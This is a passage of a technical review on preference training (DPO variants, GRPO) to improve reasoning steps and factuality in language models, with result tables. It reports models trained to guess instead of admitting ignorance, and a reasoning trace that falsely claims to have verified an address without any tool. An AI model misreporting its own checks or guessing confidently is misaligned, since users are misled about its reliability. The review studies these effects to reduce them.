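Error-injected self-editing (RISE) works at a finer scale than whole steps. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, had GPT-4o classify Qwen2-7B's errors and found that about 75% were slips inside an otherwise sensible step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a dropped term. The incorrect sum in the mod-12 trace is this kind of error.

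One way to build preference pairs is to prompt the model to put errors into its own correct steps. It replaces a number, swaps two terms or deletes one, without mentioning the mistake, and changes around ten tokens per step. For the mod-12 problem, a matching pair would be "−2505 + 12 · 210 = 15" and the same line ending in 30. Nobody has to find the error, because the edit introduced it. The pair also isolates the error far better than a Step-DPO pair does, because both steps use the same method.

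Training on pairs this similar can cause likelihood displacement, so Xu, Yu and colleagues add an NLL term that applies only when the chosen response's probability has fallen below its starting value. They also keep one ordinary whole-solution pair per problem.

### How much better than ordinary DPO?

This table gives MATH accuracy for five of the methods. The HiPO rows use the 500-problem subset.

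| Method and starting model | Before | Ordinary DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO, Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Step-DPO, Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |
| Step-Controlled DPO, Mistral-7B | 43.2% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Step-Controlled DPO, InternLM2-20B | 55.8% | 57.5% | 58.1% |
| Full-Step-DPO, DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7% | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Full-Step-DPO, Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9% | 20.0% | 55.4% |
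| RISE, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 52.2% | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| RISE, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.4% | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| HiPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1% | 60.9% | 66.5% |
| HiPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.1% | 48.3% | 47.3% |

The new method beats ordinary DPO in nine of ten rows, usually by 2 points or less. The comparison for Step-Controlled DPO is careful because Lu and colleagues gave ordinary DPO about the same number of pairs. The two large gaps need more cautious interpretation.

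In the Full-Step-DPO experiments by Xu, Mao and colleagues, ordinary DPO lowered Qwen2-7B-SFT's score from 53.9% to 20.0%. Lai and colleagues got 55.0% with the same method and model. The two teams built their pairs differently, and Xu, Mao and colleagues list a β of 0.05, where Lai and colleagues used 0.4 for models of this size. Ordinary DPO is fragile on reasoning data, but a 35-point gap over a collapsed baseline is weak evidence for the value of weighting steps.

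In HiPO's best result, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.2% to 90.1%, but Xu, Yu and colleagues measured the same model at 91.8% before any training. Some of the gain may therefore come from recovering ability that Kachroo and colleagues' test set-up had hidden, for example by teaching the model to format its answers so the grader could read them. The best HiPO model also went through three training stages in a row. The same procedure cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 7.3% to 0.7%.

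On MATH, RISE's preference pairs added less than a point over supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen solutions, which raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 52.2% to 59.1%. The pairs helped more outside mathematics. On HumanEval, a test of writing code, fine-tuning cut the score from 43.9% to 31.1%, while RISE raised it to 47.5%. With the stronger Qwen2.5 model, RISE's lead over ordinary DPO on MATH shrank to 3 problems in 5,000.

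### Fewer wrong answers or fewer false steps?

Every score in that table is for final answers. For short mathematical solutions, it is reasonable to assume that when the score rises, the steps have improved too. Lu and colleagues checked 87 solutions with right answers by hand and found errors in only 2 of the 369 steps.

It is much less safe for long traces. Those solutions averaged about four steps, and Lu and colleagues worked mainly with solutions that run code, which prevents most arithmetic errors. They also discarded solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies". Even if the same error rate held for a reasoning model, and errors were independent, a 100-step trace with a right answer would have a 42% chance of containing at least one false step.

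Step labels that depend on final answers can also miss false statements. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the version of Step-DPO used for comparison counts a step as correct if sampled continuations from it are consistent with the right answer. Sampling catches some errors in traces that reach the right answer by luck. Most continuations from "Mary Shelley, born 1796" would compute 1816, so that step would fail even though the bad trace ends in 1817. But if a trace says "Mary Shelley, born in Paris in 1797", nearly every continuation will still reach 1817, so the step passes even though she was born in London. This kind of label misses false statements that don't affect the answer, as well as those the model usually corrects later. A true step can also fail because the model is bad at the calculation that follows.

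Lai and colleagues' original procedure has the advantage that GPT-4 or a human reader can catch the Paris error. But it only uses solutions with wrong final answers, so a false step in a solution that reaches the right answer never becomes a rejected step.

Very few studies count faulty steps before and after training. Pan and colleagues did so for shortened traces, where the drop in errors was hard to separate from the drop in length. Xu, Yu and colleagues provide the best count for step-level pairs. They gave GPT-4o each MATH problem, the reference answer and the model's solution, and had it find the first error and name its type. GPT-4o was right in 46 of the 50 cases checked by hand.

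RISE reduced the slips it targeted more than ordinary DPO did. Wrong substitutions and dropped terms became less common under RISE but not under ordinary DPO. Other errors, mainly misunderstandings of the problem or of a concept, became more common after both kinds of training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE. So one type of faulty step can become less common while another becomes more common, and a single accuracy figure would not show this.

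The count records at most one error per solution, so it can't show a drop from three false steps to one. GPT-4o also had the reference answer, which probably made it less likely to look for errors in solutions that matched that answer.

Kachroo and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 rate whole responses from 0 to 10 on qualities such as coherence, and they report better organisation, logical flow and consistency after HiPO. High ratings may partly reflect a style GPT-4.1 favours, since it also wrote the segments the models trained on, and even a coherent trace can be false throughout.

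Some reviews of the field make stronger claims. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that step-level preference signals produce more faithful and interpretable reasoning than training on final answers alone. It cites Pang and colleagues' method as evidence, describing it as penalising incorrect intermediate steps, but they chose their pairs by the final answer. The accuracy scores and error counts above also don't test faithfulness.

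Nearly all of this evidence also comes from mathematics, where a model can often find a better step by trying again. Resampling from "Mary Shelley, born" helps only if the model sometimes writes 1797, the correct year. Xu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested RISE on reasoning that needs outside knowledge, such as law, medicine or finance. Their method of editing solutions to introduce errors may not work as easily there. Changing a number in a correct sum always makes it wrong, but a sampled solution with the right final answer may already contain a false date. If that date were edited, DPO would train the model to prefer one false date to another.

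## What happens when the preference labels do not track truth?

If raters prefer a fluent false answer to a blunt true one, DPO trains the model to give the false answer, and the odds rule makes that answer more probable. Suppose a model gives Mary Shelley's birth year as a bare "1797" 80% of the time and writes a polished paragraph that says 1796 the other 20%. If raters pick the paragraph in just 73% of comparisons, its probability rises to 99.98% at the optimum with β = 0.1.

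### What raters reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. A second group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a model trained on such ratings would learn to guess rather than say "I don't know".

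Raters also miss errors, even when their only job is to find them. In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for the authoritative texts. Compared with texts written without instructions about tone, crowdworkers reported more errors in the unsure texts, while the researchers found fewer.

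Automatic raters have similar biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested LLM judges and four reward models trained on Skywork, a large public preference dataset. Both favoured features such as length and vagueness more than people did. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses are chosen disproportionately often in preference datasets generally.

Biases like these do more harm than careless labelling. If raters prefer the true answer 90% of the time and 20% of the labels then flip at random, the true answer still wins 74% of comparisons, so DPO still learns to prefer it, but less strongly. By contrast, labels that flip whenever the false answer is longer teach the model to write long answers. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests both kinds of flip and notes that flips tied to an irrelevant feature bias the direction DPO learns.

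### Ranking responses by their facts

The obvious remedy is to have a fact-checker choose the preferred response. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this without human labels in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. Llama-1-7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and FActScore checked them against Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher share of supported claims became the chosen response. This gave up to 45 pairs per person, or 13,320 in total. They built a similar set from questions about 150 medical conditions.

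Llama-2-7B wrote biographies of 59 people who were not in the training set. After fine-tuning alone, it averaged 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect facts per biography. After DPO, it averaged 17.1 and 2.0, which raised its precision from 70% to 90%. On medical questions, precision rose from 64% to 78%. Tian and colleagues had used FActScore both to rank the preference pairs and to grade the results, so they also hired people to check the Llama-1 model's facts. By the human count, its precision on biographies rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as FActScore showed.

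A second version scores claims without an encyclopedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer becomes the claim's score. This raised Llama-2's precision to 85% on biographies and 70% on medical questions. The method works to the extent that the model's answers vary when a claim is false. If the model gave the false date "1796" in 19 of 20 answers, that date would score 0.95.

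These models had only one kind of task, but a general assistant also writes stories, which a fact-checker can't usefully rank. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao et al., 2024) studied this broader case with Llama-2-70B. Its ordinary DPO pairs came from the model's own ratings of how well its responses followed instructions. Training on these pairs made the model's biographies 22% longer. The average number of correct facts per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6, but incorrect facts rose from 26.8 to 35.0.

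FLAME first has the model sort prompts into those that need facts ("give me a brief history of coffee") and those that don't (a story about a pig who goes to the moon). For the factual prompts, the fine-tuning stage replaces human-written answers with the pretrained model's own, and the DPO stage adds pairs that a retrieval-based fact-checker has ranked. This table gives precision on biographies for each combination:

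| | Ordinary DPO | DPO with factuality pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.3% | 44.9% |
| FLAME's fine-tuning | 46.3% | 47.9% |

The full method gained 5.6 points over the ordinary one, and the trained model followed instructions about as well. But changing only the fine-tuning gained 4.0 points, and changing only DPO gained 2.6. The model with FLAME's fine-tuning scored 49.5% before any DPO, so even the improved DPO stage somewhat lowered its precision on biographies. On two other sets of factual prompts, that stage produced gains of 7.3 and 4.7 points.

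A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that accurate labels aren't enough either. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on pairs of biographies, with the chosen one from a version of the model with a search tool and the rejected one from the model alone. The chosen biographies were more accurate, yet DPO cut the model's precision from 35.7% to 23.5%. Lin and colleagues think the chosen biographies contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to produce unfamiliar details it couldn't get right. When both biographies came from the model alone and were ranked by FActScore, precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6%.

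FLAME doesn't seem to help with short questions. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a model trained with FLAME correctly answered 3.2% of 1,000 questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, compared with 3.4% for the model without that training. SimpleQA mainly tests knowledge, which reranking a model's own responses can't add.

### Repairing pairs that already exist

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, start from about 80,000 existing Skywork pairs and correct the labels. Their method, F-DPO, prepares the data in four steps:

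1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, marks each response as factual (h = 0) or hallucinated (h = 1).
2. A language model rewrites some of the correct answers to include two or three plausible errors, which supplies more hallucinated responses.
3. The researchers select 45,000 pairs to balance the different combinations of labels.
4. Wherever the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the two swap places.

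This leaves 20,000 pairs with a factual chosen response and a hallucinated rejected one, 15,000 pairs in which both are factual, and 10,000 in which both are hallucinated. The loss on a pair is

L_F-DPO = −log σ(β · (margin − λ · Δh)),  where Δh = h_l − h_w

After the swaps, Δh is 1 for the first group and 0 for the others, which get the ordinary DPO loss. For the first group, the penalty λ increases the margin by which the factual response must lead before the loss gets small.

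Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models with λ = 100 and had GPT-4o-mini score their answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10. They counted answers scoring below 5 as hallucinations. Ordinary DPO used the same data without the swaps or the penalty.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
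| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. F-DPO had the lowest rate in every model except Gemma-2-2B, which did best without further training. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of about 500 prompts. If so, the gap between 9.8% and 11.6% for Gemma-2-2B is nine answers and could easily be chance, as could ordinary DPO's increase for Qwen2.5-14B. Chance does not explain the large reductions. Three runs of the smallest Llama model with different random seeds also gave similar results, averaging 41.3% for ordinary DPO and 29.2% for F-DPO.

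### What a penalty of 100 does

The penalty's effect depends on β × λ, but Chaduvula and colleagues' list of training settings gives no value for β. They used TRL, a training library from the company Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation gives a default of 0.1. If they kept the default, β × λ is 10, and the weight on a pair's gradient changes from 0.1 · σ(−0.1 × margin) to 0.1 · σ(10 − 0.1 × margin):

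| Margin | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 12 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.050 |

At the start, the penalty only doubles a pair's weight. Its effect grows during training because that weight hardly falls until the margin nears 100, when the odds of the factual response have grown by a factor of about 10^43. Pairs without the penalty lose weight as usual. At a margin of 12, a pair with the penalty has over four times the weight of one without it, and at a margin of 50 about 150 times. Training therefore concentrates increasingly on the pairs that differ in truth.

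This nearly removes the fading weight, which Rafailov and colleagues found essential when unlikelihood training left a model repeating one word. F-DPO's seven models did not break down this way, and GPT-4o-mini rated all of them more helpful on the held-out prompts than before training. Three epochs at a low learning rate may have ended before the constant push did much damage.

The calculation also fits the finding that values of λ between 50 and 100 work about equally well. At β = 0.1, the starting weight is 0.099 for λ = 50 and 0.100 for λ = 100. If β were 0.01, though, λ = 100 would make β × λ only 1 and would raise the starting weight by less than half. Anyone copying the recommended λ = 100 therefore also needs to know β.

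Chaduvula and colleagues also plot the gap in implicit reward between the two responses, which grows as λ rises. The growth is weak evidence of better factuality, since a larger λ directly requires a larger gap.

### Swaps or penalty?

For Qwen2.5-14B, the swaps alone cut ordinary DPO's hallucination rate from 8.0% to 3.6%. The penalty alone cut it to 3.2%, and the two together cut it to 0.8%. Chaduvula and colleagues call the penalty the primary signal, but on this model each did about equally well alone. On Gemma-2-9B, ordinary DPO with swaps had a hallucination rate of 6.4%, slightly lower than full F-DPO's 6.8%.

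The test may not cleanly separate the effects of the swaps and the penalty. Without swaps, a misordered pair has Δh = −1, so the formula adds 100 to its margin instead of subtracting it. At β = 0.1, the weight on that pair falls from 0.05 to about 0.000005, which practically removes it from the data. If the code follows the formula, the "penalty alone" run also removed the bad labels, and some of its benefit came from that. A run that deleted the misordered pairs and used no penalty would settle the question, and might also show that most developers need only filter out such pairs.

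Another test excluded the 10,000 pairs in which both responses are hallucinated. The hallucination rate for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 0.8% to 2.4%, and the paper recommends keeping these pairs. But two of the five models tested did better without them, with the rate falling from 8.2% to 6.2% for Qwen2-7B and from 6.8% to 6.2% for Gemma-2-9B. When DPO trains on such a pair, it raises the probability of a response that GPT-4o-mini has marked as hallucinated. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by labelling each sentence and learning only from the correct sentences of the chosen response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

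### The same judge on both sides

GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and graded the results. If it had the wrong birth year for Mary Shelley, say 1796, it would mark a response that correctly said 1797 as hallucinated. F-DPO might then reverse a correctly ordered pair, and the model would score better on the test for learning the false date. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human scores on a sample of outputs and found a correlation of 0.8. This shows good agreement on which answers are better, but not whether the hallucination rates are right.

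The instructions to GPT-4o-mini also define hallucination differently for training labels and final grades. For the final grades, it was told not to be harsh and to look for clearly false claims. For the training labels, it had to mark a response as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or unverifiable, or if it left out critical facts. An honest "I'm not sure when she was born" would therefore probably be marked as hallucinated. If the other response in the pair gave a confident false date, both would count as hallucinated, and the pair would keep its original preference, which may well favour the false date.

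Even so, the factuality scores measured more than truth. One example in the appendix is a request for help breaking into an agency's encrypted communications. The ordinary DPO model complied and scored 1 out of 10 for factuality because its answer promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Some of the drop in "hallucinations" may therefore reflect more refusals of harmful requests.

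F-DPO's gains shrink on other prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, GPT-4o-mini found low hallucination rates in most models before training, and F-DPO changed those rates little. Qwen3-8B improved the most on the held-out prompts, but its hallucination rate on AlpacaEval rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Its rate on the held-out prompts before training was oddly high at 42.4%, compared with 18.2% for the older and smaller Qwen2-7B. GPT-4o-mini also rated nearly half of Qwen3-8B's untrained answers to the held-out prompts as inadequate in helpfulness, so something other than false beliefs, such as unfinished answers, may explain part of its fivefold improvement.

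TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, provides a check that does not rely on GPT-4o-mini. In its multiple-choice version, the model gets credit if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the false ones. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. On a second measure, which allows several true answers, the scores were 35.7%, 36.2% and 53.1%. These results suggest that the model learned to tell some true statements from false ones. However, the results for a third measure are identical to those for the first in all seven rows of the table, so one of the two sets is probably wrong. When the model had to write its own answers, their word overlap with the reference answers fell slightly after F-DPO. Writing a true answer takes more than ranking it above a false one, which is very close to what F-DPO trains.

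All seven models started from instruction-tuned versions, and none of the tests graded reasoning traces. Training cut off sequences at 2,048 tokens, and many reasoning traces are longer. A single true-or-false label suits a short answer but becomes less informative as responses get longer. At the error rate Lu and colleagues found in short maths solutions, 87% of pairs of 500-step traces would have a false step in both traces. For those pairs, Δh would be 0 and F-DPO would fall back on the original preference label.

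## Does DPO make reasoning models more factual, and does online reinforcement learning do better?

Developers usually build reasoning models with online reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to maths and coding problems. Chen and colleagues checked how accurate two such models are in long factual answers. They compared each with an ordinary model from the same family on six sets of prompts, with GPT-4o judging which answer was more helpful:

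| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Wins against the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets, yet GPT-4o preferred their answers overall. Such a judge would often favour the less accurate model when labelling DPO pairs. The two models in each family also differ in other parts of their training, so the table alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the drop.

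### Why rewarding answers can add hallucinations

Li and Ng found similar gaps across twelve models on three hallucination benchmarks, though some of the scores are suspiciously low. On HaluEval, the model picks the factual answer out of two, so a model that lacked the facts would score close to 50% by guessing. QwQ scored 29.6%, and a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 11.6%, so many of these responses were probably unfinished or in a format the grader couldn't read.

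Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer, and give three theoretical reasons. First, updates are noisy because only correct answers are rewarded, so most samples of a hard question produce no update. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of an update is √((1 − p)/p) times its average size, or about ten times at p = 1%. Second, the model has to keep its outputs varied to find correct answers, and varied outputs include more false ones. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never gets a reward, so it has no gradient and stays wrong.

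These arguments explain why training might fail to remove hallucinations better than they explain why it would add them, since a model that gets no update does not change. The second argument also conflicts with measurements by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. During online training on maths problems, the entropy of next-token choices fell sharply, so the outputs became less varied.

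A simpler explanation is that these rewards encourage guessing, just as benchmarks do when they give no credit for "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on factual questions, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". On four sets of questions, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, but wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. The model declined to answer about 15% of the questions before training and none afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed in the same way. This is the best evidence that the reward itself can cause hallucinations, because it compares the same model before and after training.

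### Scoring each sentence

Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), trains on the sentence scores described earlier: 1 for a sentence the evidence supports, −1 for one it contradicts, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the answer is correct.

The model writes eight responses to each question, and GRPO gives each response an advantage A, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. Ordinary GRPO applies A to every token in the response. FSPO reverses the sign for sentences whose factuality disagrees with it:

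| Sentence | In a response with A > 0 | In a response with A < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the evidence | More likely | More likely (sign reversed) |
| Contradicted by the evidence | Less likely (sign reversed) | Less likely |
| Neither | More likely | Less likely |

If the bad Shelley trace scores above its group's average because it ends in 1817, FSPO still makes "born 1796" less likely. It doesn't correct the wrong sum this way, which would probably score 0. Ordinary DPO can't make either distinction because it weights every token of the chosen trace equally.

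Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and on about 8,000 maths problems with the ordinary answer reward. The scores below are percentages of truthful or correct answers, before and after training:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
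| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

All three models started below 50% on HaluEval, so learning to answer in the expected format may explain part of that gain. The comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same questions is more informative. FSPO stayed ahead on both MATH-500 and HaluEval throughout training, and its responses were more factual at a similar length. It also beat a version that added the sentence scores to the reward without reversing any signs, so applying the factual signal to the right sentences helps. Li and Ng did not compare FSPO with DPO.

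### DPO against GRPO

Chen and colleagues compared DPO with online training. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model not trained for reasoning, and taught it to reason about factual questions. Their experiment therefore concerns how to build a factual reasoning model rather than how to make an existing one like R1 more factual.

They had Llama 4 write 7,000 fact-seeking prompts, such as a question about how anti-reflective coatings work. For each prompt used in fine-tuning or DPO, the model wrote ten responses with reasoning traces, and VeriScore, the search-based fact-checker, scored them. The training then had these stages:

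1. Supervised fine-tuning used the response with the highest precision for each of 3,000 prompts.
2. DPO used pairs from the other 4,000 prompts. Chen and colleagues took the two responses with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap was over 10 percentage points and the lengths differed by at most 10%. This left 3,700 pairs.
3. GRPO, as an alternative to DPO, started from the same fine-tuned model. It sampled four new responses per prompt and rewarded factual precision, plus a bonus of 0.1 if a language model preferred the answer to the original model's.

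The length limit matters because removing false claims shortens a response. Without the limit, DPO on these pairs would train the model to prefer shorter answers.

These are the averages over the six sets of prompts, with two further GRPO runs that tested other rewards:

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
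| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO (facts and relevance) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO (facts only) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO (facts and detail) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |

DPO made the model much more factual. Fine-tuning had gained 11 points, and DPO added another 12, ending within 0.3 points of the main GRPO model. DPO and GRPO each had the higher precision on three of the six sets.

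GRPO and DPO differ most in helpfulness, where GRPO's win rate is 16.6 points higher. Online training does not explain the whole gap, because the main GRPO run included a reward for relevance and the DPO pairs did not. GRPO with a reward for facts alone won 43.5% of comparisons, so about 11 points of the gap are associated with the relevance reward. The remaining 6 points, along with 2 points of precision and 4 more supported claims per answer, are a fairer estimate of GRPO's advantage over DPO here.

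A poor reward can harm online training too. When Chen and colleagues rewarded facts and detail but not relevance, precision reached 74.5%, but the model padded its answers with irrelevant facts and its win rate fell to 36.9%, slightly below DPO's. Researchers could test DPO on pairs in which the more factual response is also the more relevant one. If that closed most of the gap between DPO and online training, many developers would have little reason to pay for online training.

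GRPO is more demanding to run than DPO mostly because its fact-checking has to be fast. By the recipe's numbers, the DPO data required about 40,000 scored responses and GRPO only about 16,000. But each GRPO step has to wait for the scores from the previous one, and the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response. Chen and colleagues had to rewrite it to run in under five seconds, and they used 32 GPUs for the fact-checker alone, on top of 40 for training and sampling. DPO training used 16 GPUs, and its fact-checking could run beforehand at any speed.

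### The traces went unchecked

GRPO's fact-checker checked only the answer, not the reasoning trace. For the DPO pairs, Chen and colleagues write that VeriScore scored "the responses", but don't specify whether these included the traces. If they did, DPO had a different and harder target than GRPO. The paper reports no separate precision for the traces. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate how helpful each trace was, but left the ratings out of their main results because nearly all were 9 out of 10.

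In a sample answer about New York's Bellevue Hospital, the original model's output lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there and gives an exact number of emergency visits. The GRPO model's answer includes neither, but its trace contains the claim that the hospital's address should be correct because "I've verified it before", although the model had no search tool and could not have verified anything. The final answer gives the address without this claim, so the reward never penalised the claim.

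### Is it the loss or the fresh responses?

GRPO differs from ordinary DPO in its loss and in training on responses from the current model. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by running DPO online. At each step, the current model generates several responses to a prompt, a grader picks a better and a worse one, and the model trains on that pair with the DPO loss. They also tried semi-online versions, which update the model that generates the responses only every few steps.

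They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with a program that checked the answers, and separately on chat prompts with a reward model. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard columns show how often GPT-4-class judges preferred the chat models' answers to a baseline's:

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
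| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO, new responses every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Offline DPO was clearly the weakest method, but online DPO did about as well as GRPO. On the maths problems, updating the model that generated the responses only every 100 steps was enough to score 58.9%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the fresh responses rather than GRPO's loss.

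The Shelley question suggests why. When DPO makes 1796 less likely, some of its probability can go to 1798, and no offline pair lowers the probability of that year. If the model writes new responses during training, some will contain 1798. A fact-checker can reject them, and the next pairs will correct the new error. Online training may also reduce likelihood displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues added an NLL term to online DPO and saw no benefit, which they attribute to the chosen responses not becoming much less likely without it.

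Training on fresh responses also makes a model better at whatever the grader rewards, but sometimes weakens its other abilities. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. None of these tests measured hallucination.

Wei and colleagues did measure it. They compared offline DPO, repeated rounds of DPO with new pairs after each round, and GRPO. The model was again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this time with retrieved documents in the prompt. Their GRPO reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They report the share of wrong answers and a score equal to the share correct minus the share wrong, from which the other columns follow:

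| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Offline DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| Repeated DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% |
| Repeated DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% |
| Repeated DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Repeated DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| GRPO, 0 for "I don't know" | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| GRPO, −1 for "I don't know" | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |

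Offline DPO barely reduced wrong answers. Repeated rounds of DPO helped substantially until the fourth, which undid much of the progress. GRPO with a neutral reward for "I don't know" did far better than any version of DPO. It was no more accurate than the best round of DPO, but it declined to answer about 13% more of the questions and got about 13% fewer wrong.

GRPO with a reward that penalized "I don't know" (last row) was fully online, but it still left more wrong answers than three of the four rounds of DPO. It cut wrong answers from 54.1% to only 47.7%, while GRPO with the neutral reward cut them to 18.8%. Most of GRPO's improvement therefore depended on a reward that made admitting ignorance better than being wrong.

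The poor fourth round seems to conflict with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that semi-online DPO matches GRPO. The likely reason is that they regenerated the responses every 5 to 100 steps, while repeated DPO normally goes through a whole dataset first, which gives the model more time to drift from the responses it generated. Running DPO online with pairs that prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer would test this explanation, and it might match GRPO on hallucination too.

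### Setting the price of a guess

The reward for "I don't know" determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" earns a, then answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) > a,  or p > (1 + a)/2

where p is the model's chance of being right. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a on CRAG, the set of questions they trained on:

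| Reward for "I don't know" | Worth answering above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behavior changed in the direction the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for "I don't know" because it gives the highest score for correct minus wrong answers. That result is partly built into the score, which also counts "I don't know" as 0. A hospital might reasonably prefer the setting in the last row.

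A DPO pair records that "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer, but not by how much. A developer using DPO therefore has to set the model's threshold for answering indirectly, for example by changing the share of training pairs in which "I don't know" is the preferred response.

Rewarding "I don't know" also requires an accurate grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced their LLM judge with a simple rule for checking answers, wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the model declined to answer almost every question and got none right. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording would have this effect, because the model could then avoid a penalty only by declining.

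### Tests on actual reasoning models

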